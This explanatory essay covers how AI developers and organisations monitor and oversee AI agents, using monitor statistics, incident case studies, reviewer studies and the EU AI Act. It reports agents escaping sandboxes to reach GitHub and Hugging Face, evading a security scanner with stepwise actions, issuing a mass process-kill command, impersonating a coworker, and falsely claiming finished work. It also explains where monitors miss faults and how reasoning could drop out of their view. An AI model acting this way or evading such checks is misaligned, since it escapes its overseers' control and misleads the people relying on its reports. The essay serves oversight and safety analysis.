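A monitor for agents has to look at the whole session. Many safeguards check one action at a time, and OpenAI found in 2026 that this was not enough for its long-running model, which broke out of its sandbox to post results on GitHub. In another session, the model got past a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable, although it stated their purpose in its reasoning. OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false.

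OpenAI tested this monitor and the other new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out. A replayed session doesn't always go wrong in the same way, so this kind of test gives only a rough idea of how much a monitor catches. The monitor's first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt people less.

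### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI has published more than most developers about how it monitors the agents its staff use. In March 2026, it monitored its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor reviewed the agent's tool use and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. AINews put the number of monitored interactions in the tens of millions. The more serious cases reached a person within 30 minutes.

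The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. With tens of millions of interactions, the remaining 0.1% would still be tens of thousands, and they were not a random sample because they came mainly from custom or local set-ups. OpenAI found that its models too readily worked around restrictions to complete users' tasks, but it found no sabotage or scheming. The monitor also caught everything that employees had independently reported, though this is a fairly easy test because employees report only what they notice.

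One objection to this design is that a monitor built from the same model it watches might help that model hide something. OpenAI responded by running several monitors, including older models, over each session. If two monitors each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. But models from one company share much of their training, so they probably miss many of the same faults, and the true figure is likely between 1% and 10%.

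By October the system had more layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by human response. Webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026) reports that the system covers all internal Codex traffic, and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation involving a model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also monitors most work, including training, done by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

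OpenAI replayed the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face to test the upgraded system. The system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the models first escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. The engineers already knew about that incident when they upgraded the system, so a live case from September is better evidence. A model in an isolated environment found a way onto the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing it three minutes later. That is only one case, and an escape that no monitor flagged would not appear in the record.

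Eighteen minutes is fast for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 108 actions in that time. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for customers, explains that OpenAI's checks run alongside the agent and can stop a conversation, but do not hold each action for approval. It therefore tells customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions. It also warns that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and that a flag does not prove the agent disobeyed anyone.

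Much of this monitoring relies on the reasoning that models write down before they act. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra uses a more efficient method in which part of the reasoning is no longer in natural language. A reviewer that reads transcripts then has less evidence, and the operator has to rely more on probes and on records of what the agent did. Training can also make written reasoning less reliable. If a developer penalises a model whenever the monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out that reasoning while behaving the same way.

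### The arithmetic of alerts

Serious faults are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Take a service with 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 contain a serious fault. Suppose the cheap checks catch 90% of these and wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless conversations:

real alerts = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alerts = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than 1% of the 10,090 alerts are real. At five minutes each, reading them takes about 840 hours a day, the full-time work of more than a hundred people. If a second filter, the model that reads the flagged conversations, passes on 95% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones, people receive about 186 a day, and nearly half of those are real.

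| Point in the process | Serious faults still in view | Harmless conversations still in view | Time for people to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 833,000 hours |
| After the cheap checks | 90 | 10,000 | 840 hours |
| After the second filter | 85.5 | 100 | 15.5 hours |

The first filter also misses ten real faults a day and the second another four or five, so people never see about 14 of the 100. Suppose the operator lowers the first filter's threshold so that it catches 99% of the faults but flags 1% of harmless conversations. After the second filter, people then receive about 1,090 alerts a day, which take 91 hours to read and include 94 real faults. Finding each of the extra 8.5 faults takes nearly nine hours of reading, compared with 11 minutes per fault at the old threshold. That may be worth the time if the fault is an agent breaking into another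 company's computers, but probably isn't if it is a rude reply.

The second filter may also do worse than this example assumes. The false alarms that reach it are the harmless conversations that look most like faults, such as a novelist's questions about poison, and the features that triggered the first filter may mislead a language model too. If the second filter passes 5% of these false alarms instead of 1%, people will receive about 590 alerts a day and need 49 hours to read them.

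Random sampling finds few of the rare faults that the lightweight checks missed. The ten missed faults are spread over almost 10 million unflagged conversations, so a person who reads 1,000 of these a day will come across one about every 1,000 days. A model that reads 100,000 a day will come across one about every ten days, but if it wrongly flags 0.1% of what it reads, it will also produce 100 false alarms a day. Random sampling is much better at finding common faults that no check was designed to catch. A fault in 0.8% of conversations would appear about eight times in the 1,000 that the person reads each day.

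To estimate how much its monitors miss, an operator has to test them on known faults. OpenAI uses recorded incidents and simulated attacks. These tests need a fair number of cases. If a monitor catches 45 out of 50 faults, its true catch rate could be from about 78% to 97%, and that range applies only to faults like the ones in the test.

### Complaints and frustration

Users notice things no one thought to monitor, but their complaints are hard to interpret because a popular service receives them every day, and a fault that affects few answers barely changes the total. Suppose people complain ten times as often about answers affected by a fault as about ordinary ones. If the fault affects 0.8% of answers, complaints rise by only 7% (0.992 × 1 + 0.008 × 10 = 1.072), which a holiday or a rival's new product could easily hide. If it affects 16%, complaints rise by 144%.

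Most dissatisfied users never file a complaint, but their annoyance may show in the conversation. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a reasoning model to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened and assess whether something ChatGPT did could be the reason. Another step groups the results by theme. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

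In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete some data but didn't specify whether to delete certain cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted entire rows, without including a warning or suggesting a backup. The mistake became visible only when the user ran the macro, lost all the data and reported it. In another case, ChatGPTaepeatedly replied that it would finish a piece of work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. A grader that saw only the first reply in each conversation might have missed both failures.

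Conversations in which the user becomes frustrated are worth checking first because they are twice as likely as others to contain a violation, but checking only those can miss most violations. If the user's mood worsens in 5% of conversations, those conversations contain only about 10% of all violations (0.05 × 2 / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95)). Some frustration is also misplaced. One user was annoyed because ChatGPT's prompts failed to get past another service's content filter. OpenAI counted ChatGPT's false assurances as the fault, but a correct refusal would also have annoyed the user.

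Monitoring for user frustration will miss a fault that people enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. Sheahan notes that OpenAI uses users' mood only to choose which conversations to examine, and does not train its models to improve it. Such training could produce the same flattery again.

The quality of the judging model also matters. Sheahan compared three models as judges and found that GPT-5 agreed most closely with human experts on how serious each problem was, ahead of the older o3 and o1. But the test set contained a much higher share of bad conversations than real traffic does. As explained above, a judge that raises few false alarms on such a set can still raise many on live traffic.

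### From a report to a cause

When enough reports describe a similar problem, engineers look for what else the reports have in common. The most useful reports give the time, the model, the product and an exact example, because engineers can compare these details with a record of what the operator changed and when. The record has to include routine adjustments to servers as well as new models and prompts.

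When a system changes constantly, the fact that a fault began soon after a change is weak evidence that the change caused it. If an operator makes three changes a week at irregular times, a wave of complaints that starts on a random day has about a 58% chance of following some change within two days. The evidence is stronger if the fault appears wherever the change was released and nowhere else. A staged release helps show this because it leaves a group of users without the change. Comparing platforms also helps. If the same model works well through one cloud company and badly through another, the weights are probably not the cause.

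The next step is to reproduce the fault on purpose. If a fault occurs in 0.8% of attempts, engineers need about 370 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can then isolate it by changing one layer at a time and holding everything else fixed. If there are 16 recent changes, they can undo half of them, check whether the fault is still there, and repeat with the half that must contain the cause. This takes four rounds, or roughly 1,500 attempts if each round needs 370.

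Halving the list of changes works only if a single change is responsible. When there are two faults at once, undoing the change behind one leaves many of the complaints in place, and engineers may wrongly conclude that it had not caused any of them. Anthropic had three faults at once in the late summer of 2025.

### Three faults at once

Anthropic serves Claude through its own products and interface, and through the cloud services of Amazon and Google. It wants users to get equally good answers on all the chips it uses, which include Google's TPUs. Before three faults appeared in its serving software, it checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and small canary groups. None of these checks stopped the faults.

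| Fault | Went live | Models affected | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long documents | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Deployed a fix on 4 September |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted some output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rolled it back on 2 September |
| New code exposed a fault in how TPUs chose the next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Rolled it back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3 |

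The routing fault appeared while Anthropic was preparing servers for requests of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day a load-sharing change made the fault worse. Engineers did not connect the two at first because the change looked routine.

The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Users who were misrouted once tended to be misrouted again, so one person could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none. Users' reports contradicted each other, and the problem looked to Anthropic like random inconsistency.

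The output corruption was easier to recognise. A change meant to make the TPU servers faster occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. It could produce stray Thai and Chinese characters or code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change after eight days and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

The third fault had a longer history. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and then choosing at random among the more probable ones. Claude is too large for a single chip, so Anthropic spreads this calculation over many chips, which must all arrive at the same set of most probable tokens. In December 2024 engineers found that the TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token when Claude was set to choose it every time, and they added a workaround for that case.

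They later traced the dropped token to rounding. Claude calculated the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits because they ran faster that way. As a result, two steps could rank different tokens as the most probable. In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed new code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary.

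But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. To save time, the TPUs used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. It was supposed to be inaccurate only about improbable tokens, which hardly matter. For certain combinations of model and workload, however, it sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether it failed depended on unrelated operations before and after it, and even on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The code also gave correct results on ordinary processors, so testing it there would not have revealed the fault.

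Anthropic could not reproduce this fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change for that model anyway. This was sensible, since the rollback had little downside and the engineers already had good evidence from Haiku 3.5. They also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, after finding during the investigation that the exact method was no longer too slow.

When an operator announces that a fault is resolved, it has usually confirmed this only for the places where it has looked. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, shows how the diagnosis grew. On 9 September the company announced that it had resolved two faults, the misrouting and the wrongly chosen tokens, and was still monitoring reports about Opus 4.1. It thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models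 because users' reports about that model matched the second fault. The postmortem on 17 September described all three faults.

Many users had suspected Anthropic of quietly making Claude worse to save computing power. The company denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. Such a detailed account makes the denial easier to believe, though outsiders could not check it.

### Why the average hid the routing fault

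Anthropic concluded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". Those evaluations had little chance of detecting a fault that affected only 0.8% of requests. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, but if they succeeded 20 percentage points less often than the others, the average success rate would fall by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points, for example from 70% to 69.84%. By the sample-size formula for comparing two live versions, detecting that drop would take about 1.3 million graded requests before the change and as many after it.

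In the worst hour, with 16% affected, the average would have fallen by 3.2 points, and about 3,300 graded requests on each side would have been enough to detect the drop. A fault is much easier to detect once it is twenty times as common, but by then it has reached many more people.

Comparing the right groups works far better. If Anthropic had graded answers separately for each type of server, it would have compared a success rate of 70% with one of 50%, and about 90 answers from each type would have shown the difference. Even without knowing which servers to suspect, engineers could have drawn about 11,000 Sonnet 4 requests at random and recorded which server had handled each. They could have expected about 90 of these to come from the wrong type of server.

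An operator can divide its traffic by model, chip, platform, region, language and length of request, which soon produces many groups. Every day, some of them will look different by chance. The operator can filter out most of these chance differences by using a stricter threshold or checking whether the difference persists the next day. Waiting a day is reasonable for a drop in quality but much too slow for a security breach.

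Anthropic responded with evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and promised to run them continuously on the systems customers use. Testing those systems matters because a test that sends requests straight to a correctly configured server can't reveal a routing error, however many requests it sends. The new evaluations did not prevent the decline of Claude Code the following spring. The causes were in the harness, a default setting and the system prompt, so tests of the model and its servers alone would probably have missed them.

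### Privacy

The quickest way to understand a complaint is to read the conversation behind it. Anthropic's engineers often could not, because the company limits when and how staff can see what users write, especially if the user has not submitted the conversation as feedback. These limits slowed the diagnosis because engineers lacked the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and most would not expect an engineer to read those conversations because a server was misconfigured.

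False alarms make monitoring more intrusive. In the example with 10 million conversations, if every alert from the first filter went straight to staff, they would read 10,000 harmless private conversations a day. The second filter reduces this to about 100, which protects users' privacy and saves reviewers time. Staff don't see the other conversations, but a model still processes them, and some users will object to that too.

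Consent solves part of the problem. A user who presses the thumbs-down button or sends a bug report from Claude Code chooses to share that conversation, and Anthropic has promised better tools for investigating such reports without exposing anything else. Sheahan used only conversations from people whose settings allow OpenAI to improve its models with them. But people who refuse may use the product differently. If lawyers and doctors are more likely to opt out, a fault that mainly affects legal or medical questions will be under-represented in the conversations engineers can read.

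An operator can learn a good deal without reading any text, by using less revealing records such as which server handled a request, the software version, the length of the answer and whether the user asked the same thing again. Counting misrouted requests by server would have exposed the routing error on its first day, but engineers had no reason to suspect the routing until late August.

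## What human reviewers can do under time pressure

When a monitor raises an alert or an agent asks for permission, a person often has to decide whether the system may continue. That person can step in before an action, during a task or after it, and the demands on them differ at each stage.

| Form of review | What the person must know | How long they have | What they can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
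| Approving each action | What the action will do, and whether the user wanted it | Seconds, while the agent waits | Nothing needs undoing, because the action has not happened |
| Supervising, with the power to intervene | What the agent is trying to do, what it has done so far, and what normal work looks like | Until the next harmful step, which may be seconds away | Later steps, and some earlier ones |
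| Reviewing afterwards | What the result should be, and how the agent reached it | Hours or days | Whatever a backup can restore, but not a sent email or a leaked password |

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people combine setting limits in advance, watching some of the work and checking results. How closely people look depends on how much they trust the agent, how much the task matters and how much time they have.

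Leaving all review until the end of a run is risky because mistakes tend to enter early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used copies of Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it, though an attentive supervisor might have. A later reviewer would often have had fewer options, since restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

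Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company whose task required asking a coworker named Alex Turner for information. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restarting the agent would not have restored the account's original name.

### Long watches and sudden takeovers

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a plant because the machine does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge concluded that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The evidence came from studies such as Norman Mackworth's, in which people watched a pointer move round a dial and reported its rare double jumps. Making operators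 write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms therefore have to detect problems, and someone still has to notice when the alarms stop working.

The half-hour figure may not apply exactly to people who read AI transcripts, which are more varied than a dial. But faults in transcripts are just as rare. If fewer than 1% of alerts are real, as with the first filter in the earlier example, a reviewer will spend most of the day dismissing harmless conversations. Staying alert should be much easier if nearly half are real.

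Someone who takes over from a machine also needs time to find out what it has been doing. The plant operators in Bainbridge's paper might come in 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take control, to get a feel for the process. In simulator studies of automated cars, drivers usually take back control within seconds, though their driving can take longer to settle. But drivers can see the road and already know what they are trying to do. An engineer called in to deal with an agent is more like the plant operator. If the agent has taken 400 steps and each takes ten seconds to read, the engineer needs about 67 minutes to catch up. An agent that acts every ten seconds will have taken another 400 steps by then, so the engineer has to pause it before reading.

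Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and inexpensive. A person can make the decision when the process can safely keep running for several minutes. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

People also lose skills they don't use. Experienced operators moved a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshot and had to correct. An expert operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may perform like a beginner, and will probably have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Engineers who now write little code themselves may lose skill in the same way, although much of Bainbridge's evidence concerns physical control.

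The hardest problem, which Wiener raised, is that people cannot follow a machine's decisions as fast as it makes them. Reviewers can then judge only whether the results look acceptable. This is less of an obstacle when they can test the results. They can run a program without following how the model wrote it, but they have no such test for whether ChatGPT's advice about a marriage was wise.

### When people defer to the machine

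People may also stop checking because the machine is usually right. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews the research on automation bias and describes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Green cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a usually reliable automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid.

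The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

But people do not always defer to algorithms. Judges in the United States frequently override algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which has inflated detention rates, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also reports a more encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

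In these cases, people made one decision at a time and usually had some evidence of their own, such as a face or a case file. A person checking a chatbot or an agent may have less independent evidence, because the same model often wrote both the answer and the reasons for it. Automation bias could therefore be stronger, though these studies did not test that.

### Approving an agent's requests

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports testing how well people spot dangerous requests from a coding agent. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the purpose. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. A classifier,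 an AI model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers caught only six commands that the classifier let through. If both had checked every command and either could have blocked it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop may be due to fatigue or to differences between testers. People who click quickly get through more requests, so those who saw a dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start.

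There are other reasons to be careful with the 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default for most subscribers. Its evidence from real use is less clear. Users approve 97% of permission requests, which would be reasonable if nearly all the requests were harmless. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users mostly choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

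People with no software background did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one group, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because an unnecessary lounge pass is far less serious than a destructive command. Still, Yan's participants probably did better partly because they saw few requests, more than a third of those requests were overreach, and each request described its effect in plain language.

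Coding agents often give users little information when they ask for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 (including some of the same reports), the request gave too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

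Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 67% among the other developers, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

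Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were not more careful either. Among them, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, and the difference remained. The data are self-reported and don't show whether the actions approved without close review were dangerous.

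### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on such oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

Green first objects that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. An agency can get around a ban on purely automated decisions by having someone approve every one. Giving officials discretion often makes decisions worse, as with the judges. None of the seven policies that called for meaningful involvement defined it precisely.

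The second objection follows from the first. If lawmakers assume that a person will catch an algorithm's errors, they have less reason to ask whether the algorithm is good enough to use. An agency can then adopt a tool that would otherwise be hard to defend, without correcting its faults. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to oversee it.

*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. A reviewer who can only click "approve" is in a similar position, which bears on whether blaming them would be fair.

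Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. An AI company held to the same standard could not count "a person approves every risky action" as a safeguard until it had measured how often that person stops a bad action.

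### What a reviewer needs

Researchers who defend human oversight accept much of this evidence, but they see it as a reason to give reviewers better conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions, all of which effective oversight requires. The overseer must be able to change what happens (causal power) and understand the situation well enough (epistemic access). The overseer also needs self-control, which an exhausted person may lack, and fitting intentions, which include a willingness to make the effort.

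Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, turned these conditions into a practical framework after a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. They define effectiveness as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. A reviewer needs permission to intervene, the expertise to do it, and a clear division of responsibility with colleagues. The reviewer also needs to receive the relevant information in time, in a form that lets them notice and understand problems. The organisation has to consider how often the reviewer must intervene and how much effort and money each intervention takes. Targets that reward people for quickly accepting AI output make effective oversight harder.

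The framework also separates three layers of oversight. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist corrects one AI-written report, a developer notices that the system is getting less accurate and retrains it, and a compliance officer can order retraining when patient reports show a problem. This partly answers Green, because the second and third layers are meant to correct the system as well as its individual mistakes.

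Organisations often fail to give reviewers enough time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for the AI's specific weaknesses or focused on borderline cases.

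Suppose a reviewer has 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 80 answers, and checking each one properly takes two minutes. The reviewer can check only ten. If the AI graded eight of the 80 wrongly, a random sample of ten will include one of those mistakes on average. To find the other seven, an organisation has to provide more time, more people or a better way of choosing what to check. Software teams have the same problem. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

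Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that each of two overseers might leave a problem to the other. That is useful to know, but the trials did not measure whether the framework reduced harm. The researchers also acknowledge that real-time oversight may be impossible when many agents interact, and that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. So they disagree with Green less than it might seem. Green's stricter demand, that nobody deploy a system until there is evidence that its oversight works, seems right where mistakes are serious and cannot be undone. For a reversible task such as drafting text, it would probably delay useful systems for little gain in safety.

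### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law includes many of these conditions. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

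Article 14 does not apply yet because EU lawmakers have postponed it along with other high-risk rules. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, and the amendment that delayed it entered into force six days earlier, according to the law firm Cooley. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products as safety components. The first date covers areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and border control, and the second covers products such as lifts and toys, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A general chatbot or coding agent falls under Article 14 only if someone puts it to a high-risk use.

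The article goes further than the bare bans on automated decisions that Green criticised, because it covers the system's design as well as the presence of a person. Its provision on automation bias may be its weakest part, since awareness of a risk did not make developers more careful in the survey by Wu and colleagues. Gaube and colleagues say it is hard to test whether oversight meets the legal requirements. Figures on how many errors a company's reviewers catch would be much better evidence for regulators than its training records.

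### Fewer and better-chosen interruptions

If reviewers tire, asking them about more actions can make a system less safe. The number of dangerous actions they stop is

actions stopped = dangerous actions × share sent to a reviewer × share the reviewer catches

Reviewers may stop more dangerous actions if they have fewer actions to check. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. A reviewer who has to approve all 1,000 might catch 10% of the dangerous ones, or one a day. If a filter sends the reviewer only 50 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches 60% of those, the reviewer stops nearly five. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired and finds that the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the actions. This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment on people, and the best share to send depends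 on how fast real reviewers tire.

Reducing the number of requests is not enough by itself, though. In another group of Yan's experiment, 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but these participants blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two thirds of the time. Having set rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. They felt no more in control than people in the other groups.

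It may help to ask reviewers to approve whole plans rather than individual commands. Reading one plan takes less time than reading fifty commands, and a plan shows more of what the agent intends. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is unsafe, so the figures do not prove that they judge risk better when they review plans. Plan review also fits the reasons developers give for stepping in. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

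Salerno and colleagues recommend that software not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, because an agent refused one command may try another way of doing the same thing.

### Planted test cases

An operator can measure how often its reviewers catch faults by planting known ones in their work, as Anthropic did with the dangerous command. As with tests of monitors, a small number of cases gives only a rough estimate. A reviewer who catches eight out of ten planted faults could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Even when the operator has too few results to judge any one reviewer, it can pool results from several to see whether the process works.

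Planting faults also makes faults more common, which may help reviewers stay alert. But Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often for this purpose, because the people running it would stop trusting it. The operator should therefore tell reviewers that some cases are tests, and make sure that approving one has no real effect. If most reviewers miss the same kind of fault, the request is probably unclear or the workload too heavy, and disciplining individuals will not help.

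### Holding irreversible actions

A person has more time to think if the system automatically holds irreversible actions. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

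Holds can fail because software has to identify which actions need them. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the same feature, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Yan built a model that sorted agents' tools by their consequences. In simulations of rules that blocked whole categories, it let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked.

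Making the action reversible is safer where possible. If the system holds an email for ten minutes before sending it, or keeps a deleted file recoverable for a week, a reviewer can still correct a mistake that both the classifier and the user missed.

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although its testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Someone checking one important change is in a better position than someone clicking through the fiftieth request of the afternoon.

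### Summaries that mislead

An AI-written summary lets a reviewer take in hours of an agent's work in a few minutes, but the reviewer can't catch faults it leaves out. If the summary includes 90% of the faults and the reviewer recognises 80% of those, the reviewer catches 72% of the total. Even a perfect reviewer could not catch more than 90% without opening the full record.

The agent's own account is a poor basis for a summary. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from its classifier so that they cannot persuade it to approve something dangerous. When the company tried including Claude's messages and tool results, the classifier got worse at recognising actions that had gone too far. A persuasive explanation could mislead a tired person in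 the same way. A summary can also narrow what a reviewer looks for. In AuditBench, an auditing agent questioned its target much less after reading Petri's summaries.

It is better to have a separate model write the summary from the record of actions and link each statement to the step it describes. The reviewer can then check the original record for every irreversible action and a random sample of the rest. This check should include the final answer. In 26 of the 58 failed runs that Wang and colleagues scanned from one multi-agent system, a content filter had crashed the run, and the surrounding software then delivered a final answer that no agent had written.

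## Stopping and containing a system in an emergency

An operator only needs to block a single action, such as an email or a deletion, when the rest of the agent's work is sound. If the fault could be anywhere in the system, or hundreds of agents are acting at once, the operator has to stop much more, often before anyone knows the cause. A wider stop is more likely to end the harm, but it also cuts off more people who rely on the system.

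### Measures short of a shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a developer can do when a model proves dangerous after release. It focuses on catastrophic risks, but the measures also suit smaller faults.

| Measure | Examples | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block abusive accounts, or keep access only for approved customers | The full system, for everyone else |
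| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour, or an agent's calls to other software | Everything, but more slowly |
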